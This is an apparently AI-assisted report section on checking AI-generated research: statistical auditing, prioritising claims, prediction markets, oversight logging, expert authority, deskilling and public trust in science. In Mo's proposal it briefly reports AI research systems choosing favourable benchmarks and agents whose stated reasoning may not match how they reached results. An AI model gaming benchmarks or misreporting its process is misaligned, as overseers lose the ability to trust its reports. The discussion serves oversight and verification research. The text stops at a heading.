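Despite the subject's urgency, later COVID-19 preprints drew less attention than earlier ones. Fraser and colleagues estimate that the rate at which people viewed a COVID-19 preprint fell by 24% for each month later it was posted, compared with 7% for preprints on other subjects. At that rate, a preprint posted in July drew less than a fifth as many views as one posted in January. Some of the decline reflects less time online, but the researchers saw a similar trend when they counted only views soon after posting. Readers also commented on fewer preprints as the year went on.

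So the quick correction of the *Lancet* paper is a poor guide to what would happen to an ordinary result. If AI systems produce thousands of plausible papers on subjects that few people follow, most will be like the Egyptian trial, with nobody opening the data file. Some may also describe work that nobody did, as papers in the Carnegie Mellon test did. Journals could catch some of these problems by requiring an independent person to examine the data before they accept a paper. Large shared trials use scarce patients better than many small ones do, but somebody first has to decide which few questions to test.

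## Choosing what to check when not everything can be checked

AI can make findings less reliable on average by making research cheaper, even if researchers run every test as carefully as before. People try their most promising ideas first when tests are expensive. As tests get cheaper, they also try ideas they would once have dropped, so a smaller share of the claims they test are true.

Suppose a share *π* of claims is true. A test detects a true effect with probability *P*, called its power, and wrongly gives a positive result for a false claim with probability *α*. The share of positive findings that are true is then

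*πP* / (*πP* + (1 − *π*)*α*)

If researchers test 1,000 claims with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and 10% of the claims are true, the tests confirm 80 of the 100 true claims and 45 of the 900 false ones, so 64% of positive findings are true. If only 1% of the claims are true, the tests confirm 8 true claims and about 50 false ones, and the share of positive findings that are true drops to about 14%. John Ioannidis drew attention to this problem in his essay "Why most published findings are false". *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) lists that essay among the reasons for the large replication projects.

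If the number of claims doubles and the base rate stays at 10%, 64% of findings are still true, but the same number of checkers face twice as many false findings.

Agents can also produce false findings by trying many analyses of the same data and reporting only those that give positive results. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* warns that thousands of agents working on one open dataset would do this on a huge scale. The essay suggests that, as in machine learning competitions, organisers release some data for exploration and keep the rest private for a final test. In the example with 1% true claims, retesting the 58 positive findings on the private data would leave about six true ones and two or three false ones, raising the share that are true from 14% to 72%. This test would not expose a fault that affects the whole dataset, such as a badly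 calibrated instrument.

A proof assistant's false-positive rate is practically zero, so the proofs it accepts are sound however many bad ones people submit. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of AI-driven discovery, treats formal proof as the ideal case for this reason. In other fields, outsiders can estimate the base rate of correct results only if labs disclose their failed attempts.

### Auditing a batch by random sample

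Checkers can estimate how many results in a batch are wrong by examining a random sample. OpenAI's October release of AI-written mathematics contained 372 families of results. If specialists drew 30 families at random and checked them thoroughly, the chance of finding no errors would be about (1 − *w*)³⁰, where *w* is the share of the batch that is wrong. That chance is 4% when *w* is a tenth. If they found no errors, they could therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 33 families, about a tenth of the batch, are wrong. In general, a sample of *n* results with no errors rules out error rates above roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

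If each check took a specialist a month, checking the sample would take two and a half years of work, and checking the whole batch would take 31. But to show with the same confidence that no more than three families are wrong, specialists would have to check 196. They could save time by sampling only from the 419 results that had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them.

The calculation assumes that checking catches every error. If checkers caught only 30% of errors, as referees did in the *BMJ* experiment, finding no errors in a sample of 30 would be consistent with about a third of the batch being wrong.

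Kevin Buzzard also went through 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts, but all were in number theory, so his reading reveals little about the error rate elsewhere. Choosing easy papers can be just as misleading. Suppose 40% of a batch are short proofs, 1% of them wrong, and the rest are longer proofs, 15% of them wrong, so that 9.4% of the whole batch is wrong. Someone who checks 30 short proofs has a 74% chance of finding no errors, compared with about 5% for someone who checks 30 proofs chosen at random. Readers who choose by interest may pick surprising claims, which could be wrong more often than the rest.

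A random sample can also lose its value if checkers skip the hard cases. In the SCORE replications, teams started work on only 198 of 1,500 eligible papers. An auditor should therefore report how many sampled results nobody managed to check, instead of quietly replacing them with easier ones.

### Ranking the claims

Random sampling finds few of the errors in a batch, so a field that wants to prevent harm also has to decide which claims to check first. One simple rule is to multiply the chance that a claim is wrong by the harm the error would do, including to later results that rest on the claim, and divide by the effort the check takes. The table applies this rule to three invented claims and measures harm in months of wasted research.

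| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Work lost if wrong | Cost of check | Expected work saved per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine analysis with its code attached | 10% | 5 months | 1 hour | 0.5 months |
| Lemma used in 40 later papers | 2% | 120 months | 20 hours | 0.12 months |
| Startling new material that nobody uses yet | 80% | 6 months | 160 hours | 0.03 months |

The claim most likely to be wrong can rank last for checking if checking it takes a lot of work and little depends on it. Elgazzar's ivermectin trial would have ranked near the top, because doctors and meta-analyses relied on it and its data file took little work to check.

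It is hard to count how many results depend on a claim, because a citation may be only a passing mention. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that ordinary papers hide these logical dependencies in prose, which makes checking harder for both people and AI.

Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a more detailed score for matching claims with checkers:

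priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) / expected cost

Fit is the checker's competence for the task. Independence is lower if the checker shares a laboratory, AI model or code with the authors. Marginal gain is how much a check of a given depth would add to what people already know. The score uses uncertainty where the simpler rule uses the chance of error. Using uncertainty makes sense when readers already distrust a doubtful claim, because a failed check would change few minds. The simpler rule is better when doctors or engineers are acting on the claim despite the doubts.

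Zong and Zhang call the score a starting point, and nobody has tried it in practice. The score multiplies and divides seven rough estimates. If each were off by a factor of two and every error pushed the score the same way, it would be off by a factor of 128.

### What forecasters can predict

Prediction markets can help estimate the chance that a claim is wrong. Traders buy contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the final price is the group's estimate of the probability that it will. Gordon and colleagues pooled forecasts of 103 findings from four replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences. If a price of 0.50 or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for surveys of the same people. Always predicting failure would have been right about half the time. Forecasters were too optimistic, since the average price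 was 0.63 and only 49% of the findings replicated.

Newer tests give similar or weaker results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that market prices implied 70% of 28 classic psychology findings would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. Forecasters in SCORE assessed 3,000 papers, so the method can handle large numbers. According to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, the median accuracy was 73% for markets and 68% for structured group discussions. But the researchers could compare the forecasts with only 37 replications, so the true accuracy of the markets could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

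The most direct evidence on choosing what to check comes from *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, in which Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders were told that the prices would determine which studies the team repeated. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 with the lowest. Repeating the bottom 12 exposed eight failures, whereas 12 random picks would have exposed five or six at the 46% failure rate of all 26 repeated studies.

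The team also repeated two studies chosen at random from the other 17. This gave every study some chance of being repeated, so traders had a reason to bet even on those unlikely to be picked.

Prediction markets normally pay out only after somebody has done the replication. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes surrogate scoring, a method for surveys that estimates each person's accuracy from other participants' forecasts. This lets organisers pay participants as soon as all the forecasts are in, but the method may work poorly if everyone shares the same mistaken belief.

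These tests covered published social and behavioural research by people, and forecasters may find AI-written claims harder to judge. Automated forecasts are cheaper, but in the last round of its competition, the Center for Open Science found that the claims the models rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest using forecasts to find the studies that experts are least sure about, and consider replication itself much more informative.

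### Verification cascades

*The Verification Bottleneck*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, proposes combining prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly-detection software to decide which claims people check first. Claims would then pass through a "verification cascade" of increasingly deep checks, and their status would depend on how far they got. New AI-generated claims would count as provisional knowledge until they met stated conditions for promotion.

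A cascade can save a great deal of work. In the example with 1% true claims, a third independent test of the nine or so survivors would raise the share of true claims from 72% to 98%. The second and third rounds together need only 67 tests, compared with 1,000 in the first. But about half of the true claims would be rejected in one of the three rounds, so researchers need a way to appeal or retest. If the three tests miss the same kinds of error, the share of true claims among the survivors will be much lower than 98%.

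The proposal is weaker on how to choose what enters the cascade. Software that looks for anomalies will tend to flag true claims that are surprising and pass false ones that look ordinary. For example, Surgisphere's study of blood-pressure drugs agreed with other research and drew little attention for three weeks.

AI could do some of the early screening. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) analyses how to use a low-effort, unreliable screen so that more demanding checks go only to the most promising claims. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes such a screen for mathematics, OSVERIFY, which first lists possible errors and then checks whether they are real. It aims to remove as many invalid solutions as possible while losing very few valid ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid, and a filter removes 80% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones.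 Experts would then have 275 proofs to read, 95 of them valid.

Such filters may work less well outside mathematics. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a test in which language-model judges were less than 55% accurate and did worst at checking evidence.

### Mo's proposal for AI agents

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), an ICML position paper, argues that AI agents are not accountable in the way human scientists are. Colleagues can question a human scientist, who may lose a reputation or a job for dishonest work. An AI agent has no reputation or job to lose, and its explanation of a result may not match how it reached that result. Mo wants research software to record prompts, outputs and decisions automatically, and cites a study of two AI research systems whose faults, such as choosing favourable benchmarks, were easy to overlook in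 the final papers. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them.

Review would have three tiers. Software would check everything for consistency and basic statistical errors, people would inspect random samples and anything flagged, and experts would fully review high-stakes claims. AI agents would also stop for human approval at certain points, such as when they move from exploratory work to testing a hypothesis, use up a set amount of computing, produce unusual results or report low confidence.

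The random samples are valuable because they can reveal errors that the software misses. Low confidence is a poor trigger for checking, at least for now, given how uninformative agents' stated confidence was in Nadgir and colleagues' tests. Mo also suggests lighter oversight for agents with a good record in a field, but that record could belong to a different model, since Mo warns elsewhere that companies can change the model behind an agent without notice.

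Mo estimates that the gap between what AI produces and what people can check could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. Mo assumes that the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months while human checking capacity stays the same. But an agent that can work on longer tasks does not necessarily produce proportionally more results, and the estimate leaves out any help that AI gives to checkers.

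Mo argues that using AI to check AI only moves the problem, because someone must then check the checker, and so on until a human decides. That is too strong for mathematics, where a proof assistant's kernel can settle whether a formal proof is valid. In other fields, people can measure an AI checker's error rate by rechecking a sample of its decisions. In *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?*, the blogger elmerdata gives a better reason to keep people in charge: institutions can hold them responsible, even if they make as many mistakes as machines.

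Mo concedes that the records could burden poorly funded laboratories and discourage early exploration, and suggests subsidies and exemptions. Exempting exploration would be risky because reviewers need to know how many ideas an agent tried before one worked, and those records would be missing.

### Labels for how far a result has been checked

Zong and Zhang propose labels that readers could see beside each claim:

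| Level | What somebody has done |
|---|---|
| 0 | Noted what the work is relevant to |
| 1 | Summarised its claims, assumptions and limits |
| 2 | Checked one component, such as a proof step or citation |
| 3 | Audited a substantial part of the proof or methods |
| 4 | Run the supplied code or inspected the data |
| 5 | Reproduced the results with much the same data and procedure |
| 6 | Replicated the finding with independent evidence |
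| 7 | Used or extended the result successfully |

Each label would apply to one claim in one version of a paper, because a check of an old version might not cover a new one. OpenAI, for example, revised 14 of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them. Contributors would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, and failed or inconclusive checks would stay visible.

Readers could easily mistake the levels for a scale of reliability. An AI agent can raise a paper to level 4 by running its code for a few cents, without anyone asking whether the study was well designed, whereas a level 3 audit might take an expert a week. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed an extremely strict check before anyone could summarise its argument, as level 1 requires. Listing each check with its outcome would be clearer than showing only the highest level reached. Zong and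 Zhang accept that each field should define its own standards of evidence.

They also recognise that a flood of weak papers might gain some legitimacy just by appearing in the system. They would screen papers for basic completeness, discourage mass submissions and mark unchecked work "no qualified evaluation recorded". Readers may still ignore that mark, as many ignored the warnings on COVID-19 preprints.

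### Who would pay and who would decide

Mo asks funding agencies to pay for tools that record and check AI-assisted research. Zong and Zhang want a consortium to run their system, verify contributors' identities privately and make each check citable, so that checkers get credit. A sample audit of OpenAI's release would be affordable. Its two and a half years of specialist work would cost about $345,000 at the $69 an hour that Aczel and colleagues used for American referees. OpenAI could pay this more easily than a mathematics department could, but somebody else should draw the sample and choose the checkers.

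Funders could also pay forecasters. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* describes Robin Hanson's suggestion that funders use prediction markets to encourage work on questions they care about, without committing money to a particular research group. Funders would still choose the questions, and claims that matter mainly to small fields or poor countries might never become a priority.

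Somebody also has to decide how much a wrong drug claim matters compared with a wrong lemma, and no formula can settle that. Elmerdata points to US federal agencies, which publish their criteria for reviewing research, use several reviewers, disclose conflicts of interest, keep written records and leave the final decision to a named, accountable official. A panel that ranks claims could work the same way. But publishing the ranking rule would let authors learn to avoid checks, for example by playing down how much depends on their results. To deter this, the panel could reserve perhaps a tenth of its budget for claims drawn at random, so that every author faces some chance of a check.

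## Whether human experts keep their authority

Researchers have to take most results on someone else's word, however well their field chooses what to check, and they did so long before AI. In 1983, 99 physicists submitted a paper on short-lived charmed particles. For *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked one of them how the team had done the work. Building and improving the equipment had taken about 50 person-years, and collecting the data another 50. Five groups then examined more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Nobody could have repeated the experiment alone, and a better technique would probably have overtaken the result within a few years.

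An epistemic authority is a source whose word gives other people good reason to believe something they cannot check themselves. Physicists are authorities for one another in this sense. Researchers now have to decide how far to treat AI systems as authorities, and how much weight to give their own judgement when an AI system disagrees with them.

### Knowing something at second hand

Hardwig argues that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any evidence for it. Suppose a cancer researcher has studied laetrile, a supposed cancer cure, and found that it does not work. If a patient has good reasons to think the researcher knows the subject, it is rational for the patient to believe her. Those reasons do not strengthen the case against laetrile, because they concern only the researcher.

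On this view, laypeople who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Laypeople can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is good. They can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is protecting colleagues. If the best experts disagree, laypeople should suspend judgement where they can.

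A chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. For the physics paper, different people had different parts of the evidence. Hardwig suggests that in such cases, either a person can know something without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or the knower is the whole community, whose members have the evidence and the understanding between them.

The second description does not fit Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Once the kernels had accepted it, mathematicians had excellent evidence that the theorem was true, but even as a group they could not explain why it was true. A reader who trusts an AI-written result that nobody has formalised or refereed is in a weaker position, because the only evidence for it is the model's own text.

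In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that this kind of trust is at least partly blind and depends on the expert's honesty as well as competence.

### Goldman's tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argued that laypeople can often find reasons to trust one expert over another without understanding the subject. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and most of these kinds of evidence are harder to use when judging AI systems.

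Laypeople usually cannot judge a technical argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters have both. Language models answer almost any objection quickly and fluently whether or not they are right, so a layperson learns little from watching one argue. Their explanations can be wrong even on narrow questions, as people found when they checked the ones Kohler and colleagues' system produced.

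A degree is useful evidence of expertise because examiners who know the field have tested the candidate, and because people who pass an exam usually have related skills that the exam did not test. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a benchmark score, which is a less reliable guide to performance on other tasks. Codex, for example, reproduced far fewer published papers than one would expect from its model's benchmark score.

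To show how much interests matter, Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded work on drugs they expected to do well, but knowing who paid is still a reason for caution. An AI system has no salary or career, but the company that sells it gains from impressive results and decides which ones to publish. It is easy to find out who owns a model, but harder to act on that information when all the most capable models belong to companies with similar interests.

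Goldman thinks that past success may be the best evidence a layperson has for judging experts. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the astronomer's prediction was right. AlphaFold earned its reputation in a similar way, in the CASP contest for predicting protein structures. Each protein could have had so many shapes that lucky guesses cannot explain AlphaFold's success.

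A convincing track record, though, needs many cases, including the failures. It also covers only one version of the system. Goldman argues that laypeople can extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts train. It is less safe to extend trust from one model to the next, because the company may have changed the training, and the new version may make mistakes that the old one did not.

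### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts is evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree on a false claim. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the opinion of a thousand followers is worth no more than the guru's alone. Goldman expresses this in terms of probability. Once a first expert has accepted a claim, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

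P(second accepts | first accepts, claim true) / P(second accepts | first accepts, claim false)

An expert who blindly follows another adds no evidence, because they would agree whether the claim was true or false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If one expert accepts the claim, it is 80% likely to be true. If a second expert judges independently and also accepts it, the probability rises to 94%. If the second expert instead agrees with the first 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, their agreement raises the probability only to 86%.

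A second expert is partly independent, even without running a separate experiment, if they listen to the first expert's reasons, think of ways those reasons might fail, and find that they hold up.

Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, finds this test unsatisfactory because people who argue with one another and divide up the work often reach better conclusions than people working alone. He proposes that a consensus is good evidence when shared knowledge best explains it. He says this requires that the specialists share basic terms and standards of evidence, that different lines of evidence appear to agree, and that the group is socially diverse.

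Miller's examples show how a consensus can fail each condition. A 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo reached agreement partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" open to different interpretations. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, while evidence for a bacterial cause was largely ignored. An influential 1954 paper had dismissed the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to try to overturn the consensus. Miller also imagines that several kinds of studies all find passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies are then found to have funded every one. The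 evidence would look as varied as before, but the funding would explain the consensus better than knowledge would.

He does not require unanimity. If each of 100 specialists has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is under 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

Specialists who all consult the same few models could appear to meet these conditions. If a panel of men and women from public and private laboratories in a dozen countries all used one model to search the literature, write the analysis code and check their reasoning, their lines of evidence would be less independent than they seemed, and their different backgrounds would do less to expose the model's mistakes. Using models from several companies helps only partly, because those models often make the same errors.

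The damage depends on how often specialists adopt the model's answer instead of judging for themselves. Suppose ten specialists all accept a claim. Without help, each would accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The model accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The table shows how many independent specialists would have to agree to provide equally strong evidence.

| How often each specialist adopts the model's answer | Ten who agree are worth |
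|---|---|
| Never | 10 independent specialists |
| Half the time | 4.5 |
| 80% of the time | 2.5 |
| Always | 1.6 |

Each specialist becomes more accurate by using the model. One who adopts its answer 80% of the time accepts 88% of true claims and 12% of false ones. Individuals therefore have good reason to consult it, even though the group's agreement becomes much weaker evidence. Specialists could avoid most of this loss by recording their own answers before consulting the model, so that outsiders can count both.

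### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Some philosophers think an authority needs only a good enough track record. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that people can justifiably rely on a computer simulation whose steps they cannot follow, provided they have good evidence that it is reliable, such as past successes. If the same holds for AI, people should defer to a proven system, as patients should defer to doctors, because those who override it will usually be wrong more often. Many biologists already defer to AlphaFold in this way.

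Researchers often ask questions unlike those a system has already answered. A system that has been right thousands of times may still have no record on the kind of claim that would overturn a theory, which is where specialists most need help. Deferring to a system can also let its record go out of date. If biologists stopped measuring the structures that AlphaFold predicts, they might not notice when it failed on an unfamiliar kind of protein.

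Others hold that an AI system can be a useful instrument but never an authority, because nobody answers for its claims or can give its reasons. This view draws on Hardwig's point about honesty and Mo's argument that AI agents have no reputation to lose. *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2012) raises a more political worry. It contrasts trust between scientists with a case in which an unaccountable institution imposed knowledge, and argues that Hardwig's account suits democratic practice less well than many philosophers have assumed. A company that releases a claim without disclosing its prompts and failures or giving access to its model looks more like that institution than like a colleague.

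Human science does not fully meet this standard either. None of the 99 physicists could give the reasons for everything in their paper. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. People can also take responsibility for a claim that a machine produced, as doctors do when they act on a laboratory test. An AI's lack of accountability is therefore a good reason to require a named person to take responsibility for every published AI result, but a weaker reason to disbelieve a system that has been right hundreds of times on similar questions.

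Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, argues in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that experts will keep their authority by using it differently. Experts have traditionally earned their standing by solving problems and writing papers. Yates expects the scarcer skill to become judging which questions are worth asking and which correct results matter. An AI system could prove that the square of any multiple of 2 is a multiple of 4, then that the square of any multiple of 3 is a multiple of 9, and continue forever without adding an idea. He wants journals to make authors explain what is new in a paper, why it matters and what role AI played. Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can also imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and decide what to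 pursue next.

People may not be good enough at this kind of judgement to base their authority on it. Yates accepts that mathematicians have sometimes recognised an idea's importance only decades later, and the paired committees at NeurIPS often disagreed about which papers to accept. AI systems may also learn to judge, and Co-Scientist already ranks hypotheses, sometimes well. For now people seem to have the advantage, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up promising ideas too early, though a later model might choose better.

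### People and AI deciding together

Specialists who supervise AI systems have to know when to overrule them, and experiments suggest that people often do this badly. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

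Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a specialist 70% of the time. If the specialist overrules the system in 20% of cases, chosen roughly at random, the pair is right 86% of the time. If the specialist overrules it only in the 10% of cases where the system is right just 40% of the time, the pair is right 93% of the time. The specialist is equally accurate in both scenarios, so the difference comes entirely from which cases the specialist overrules.

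Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with only references. The physicians had no training in using the model, and written cases leave out much of the difficulty of examining a patient, so the study is weak evidence of how doctors and AI would perform in a clinic. But it shows that giving experts a better tool may not improve their decisions much.

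Most of these experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier and questions with known answers. Newer models are stronger, so if the pattern holds, people working with AI will do worse than the AI alone more often. Research questions rarely have known answers, so a specialist who overrules an AI may not learn for years whether the decision was right. Catching a mistake can also take deep knowledge. Vivek Natarajan, who works on Co-Scientist at Google DeepMind, says one invented claim on the tenth page of an output can invalidate all of it.

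### Loss of skill

People who rely on a system may get worse at the work it does for them, and then at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

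| Examinations | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The drop of six percentage points in unaided examinations is large enough to matter to patients, and chance would rarely produce it. But the researchers did not assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, so other changes could explain some of it. Doctors carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and may have been more rushed. They also found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months before, which suggests that the later patients had fewer to find or that something else had changed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire, and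 the doctors may instead have paid less attention when they knew the software was off. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to use AI and later tested all of them without it would separate these explanations.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. For example, a researcher who reads a clear AI summary of a field can mistake the summary's clarity for their own grasp of the subject.

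Messeri and Crockett also warn that scientists may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. A field that came to rely on AlphaEvolve, for example, could neglect problems that nobody knows how to score. Scientists may also assume that AI has no point of view, although its training data and designers give it one. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a monoculture in farming, which grows efficiently but can be destroyed by a single disease.

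Their paper is a warning based on research into how people think and how science works. It does not measure how often these illusions occur in laboratories. Hardwig's physicists also relied on work they did not understand, and physics did not suffer for it, but each of them could name the colleagues who understood the rest. Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* notes a tension that applies to both cases. People who believe a doctor's assurance that vaccines are safe seem to give up the effort to understand why. A scientist can do this on most subjects, but if everybody in a field does it on the same subject, nobody is left to notice a mistake.

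### Training the next experts

Specialists have usually learned to judge research by doing it, including the routine parts that agents now do well. Google DeepMind warns that AI agents could de-skill new scientists before they develop the judgement to use them. It suggests that graduate training include periods of work without agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided.

An experiment with school students suggests that the design of the tool matters too. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat tool scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Other students used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They scored 127%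 higher than those without AI on the practice problems and about the same on the exam. School exercises differ greatly from doctoral research, and doctoral students may be better at noticing when they are not learning. But supervisors who see only the finished work could not tell the two groups of AI users apart, because both would look better than students who had worked alone.

Universities therefore need other ways to find out what a trainee understands. Yates recommends seminars, discussions and collaborations, where people have to defend an argument and connect it to other ideas. These take far more of a specialist's time than reading a thesis, and specialists already need that time to check AI-written results. If a department examined 40 students for an extra two hours each year, with two examiners present, it would need 160 hours of examiners' time, as much as 80 two-hour referee reports.

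Trainees also need jobs. Google DeepMind expects junior scientists to worry that institutions will spend their budgets on computing instead of staff. A laboratory that replaced its trainees with agents would save money immediately and might produce more papers. But ten or twenty years later, when its senior scientists retired, the field would have too few people who had ever done the work unaided. Each laboratory can hope that others will train its future staff, so funders may have to pay for trainee posts separately from computing.

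## Public trust and understanding when the science changes fast

People who never read a scientific paper still act on science when they accept a vaccine or vote on energy policy. They rely on scientists and on the doctors, officials and journalists who pass on the findings. If findings change often, the public also has to decide whether a change means that scientists are correcting earlier errors or that the experts never knew the answer.

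### How much people trust scientists

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table combines figures from *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) with the separate answers about medical scientists in Pew Research Center (2026).

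| Survey | Scientists: at least a fair amount | Scientists: a great deal | Medical scientists: at least a fair amount | Medical scientists: a great deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 87% | 39% | 89% | 43% |
| December 2021 | 77% | 29% | 78% | 29% |
| Autumn 2023 | 73% | 23% | 78% | 25% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 28% | 79% | 29% |

Most of the decline in confidence in scientists came in the first two years of the pandemic, and most of it was among Republicans, whose confidence dropped by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. By October 2025, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence. Scientists still ranked alongside the military and well above business leaders and elected officials.

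According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the US General Social Survey has found since 1973 that more than 80% of Americans have at least some confidence in the scientific community. The share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022, as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions.

Trust in scientists is also fairly high elsewhere. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. The survey was online, so it over-represented educated people in some countries where few people use the internet.

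The newest global figures show a decline in trust in science. The health foundation Wellcome (2026) surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. In the 108 countries that also took part in 2018 and 2020, the share with at least some trust in science rose from 77% to 80%, then fell to 72% in 2025, Gale reports in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey*. The share with little or no trust rose from 13% to 19%, according to Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind*, which quotes Wellcome's Mark Henderson as saying there is no "wholesale collapse".

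The two series show opposite trends for the United States. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Das Vertrauen in die Wissenschaft sinkt weltweit* reports that science's standing there has risen since 2018, while Pew's figure for scientists is nine points lower than in January 2019. The difference may come from the questions, because a person can trust science and still doubt that scientists act in the public's interest.

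### Trust, belief and following advice

Cologna and colleagues measured several kinds of trust separately. Across the 68 countries, 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. Three quarters agreed that scientific methods are the best way to find out whether something is true. Trust in the methods and trust in scientists correlated at 0.47, so many people rated one much higher than the other. "Scientists" is also a broad label, and *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises surveys for treating all scientific occupations alike.

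People who trust science do not necessarily take its advice. Wellcome asked people what they do when a doctor or nurse recommends a vaccine. According to Gale, 34% want it immediately, 48% prefer to think about it and 15% do not get vaccines. Among those who want it immediately, 36% trust science a lot, compared with 18% of those who do not get vaccines. Since 26% of all respondents trust science a lot, these figures imply that slightly under half of that group would want the vaccine immediately.

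*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a vaccine during the pandemic. People whose description was open about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. A health agency that judged its messages only by how many people agreed to a vaccine would miss the effect on trust.

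### What uncertainty and reversals do to trust

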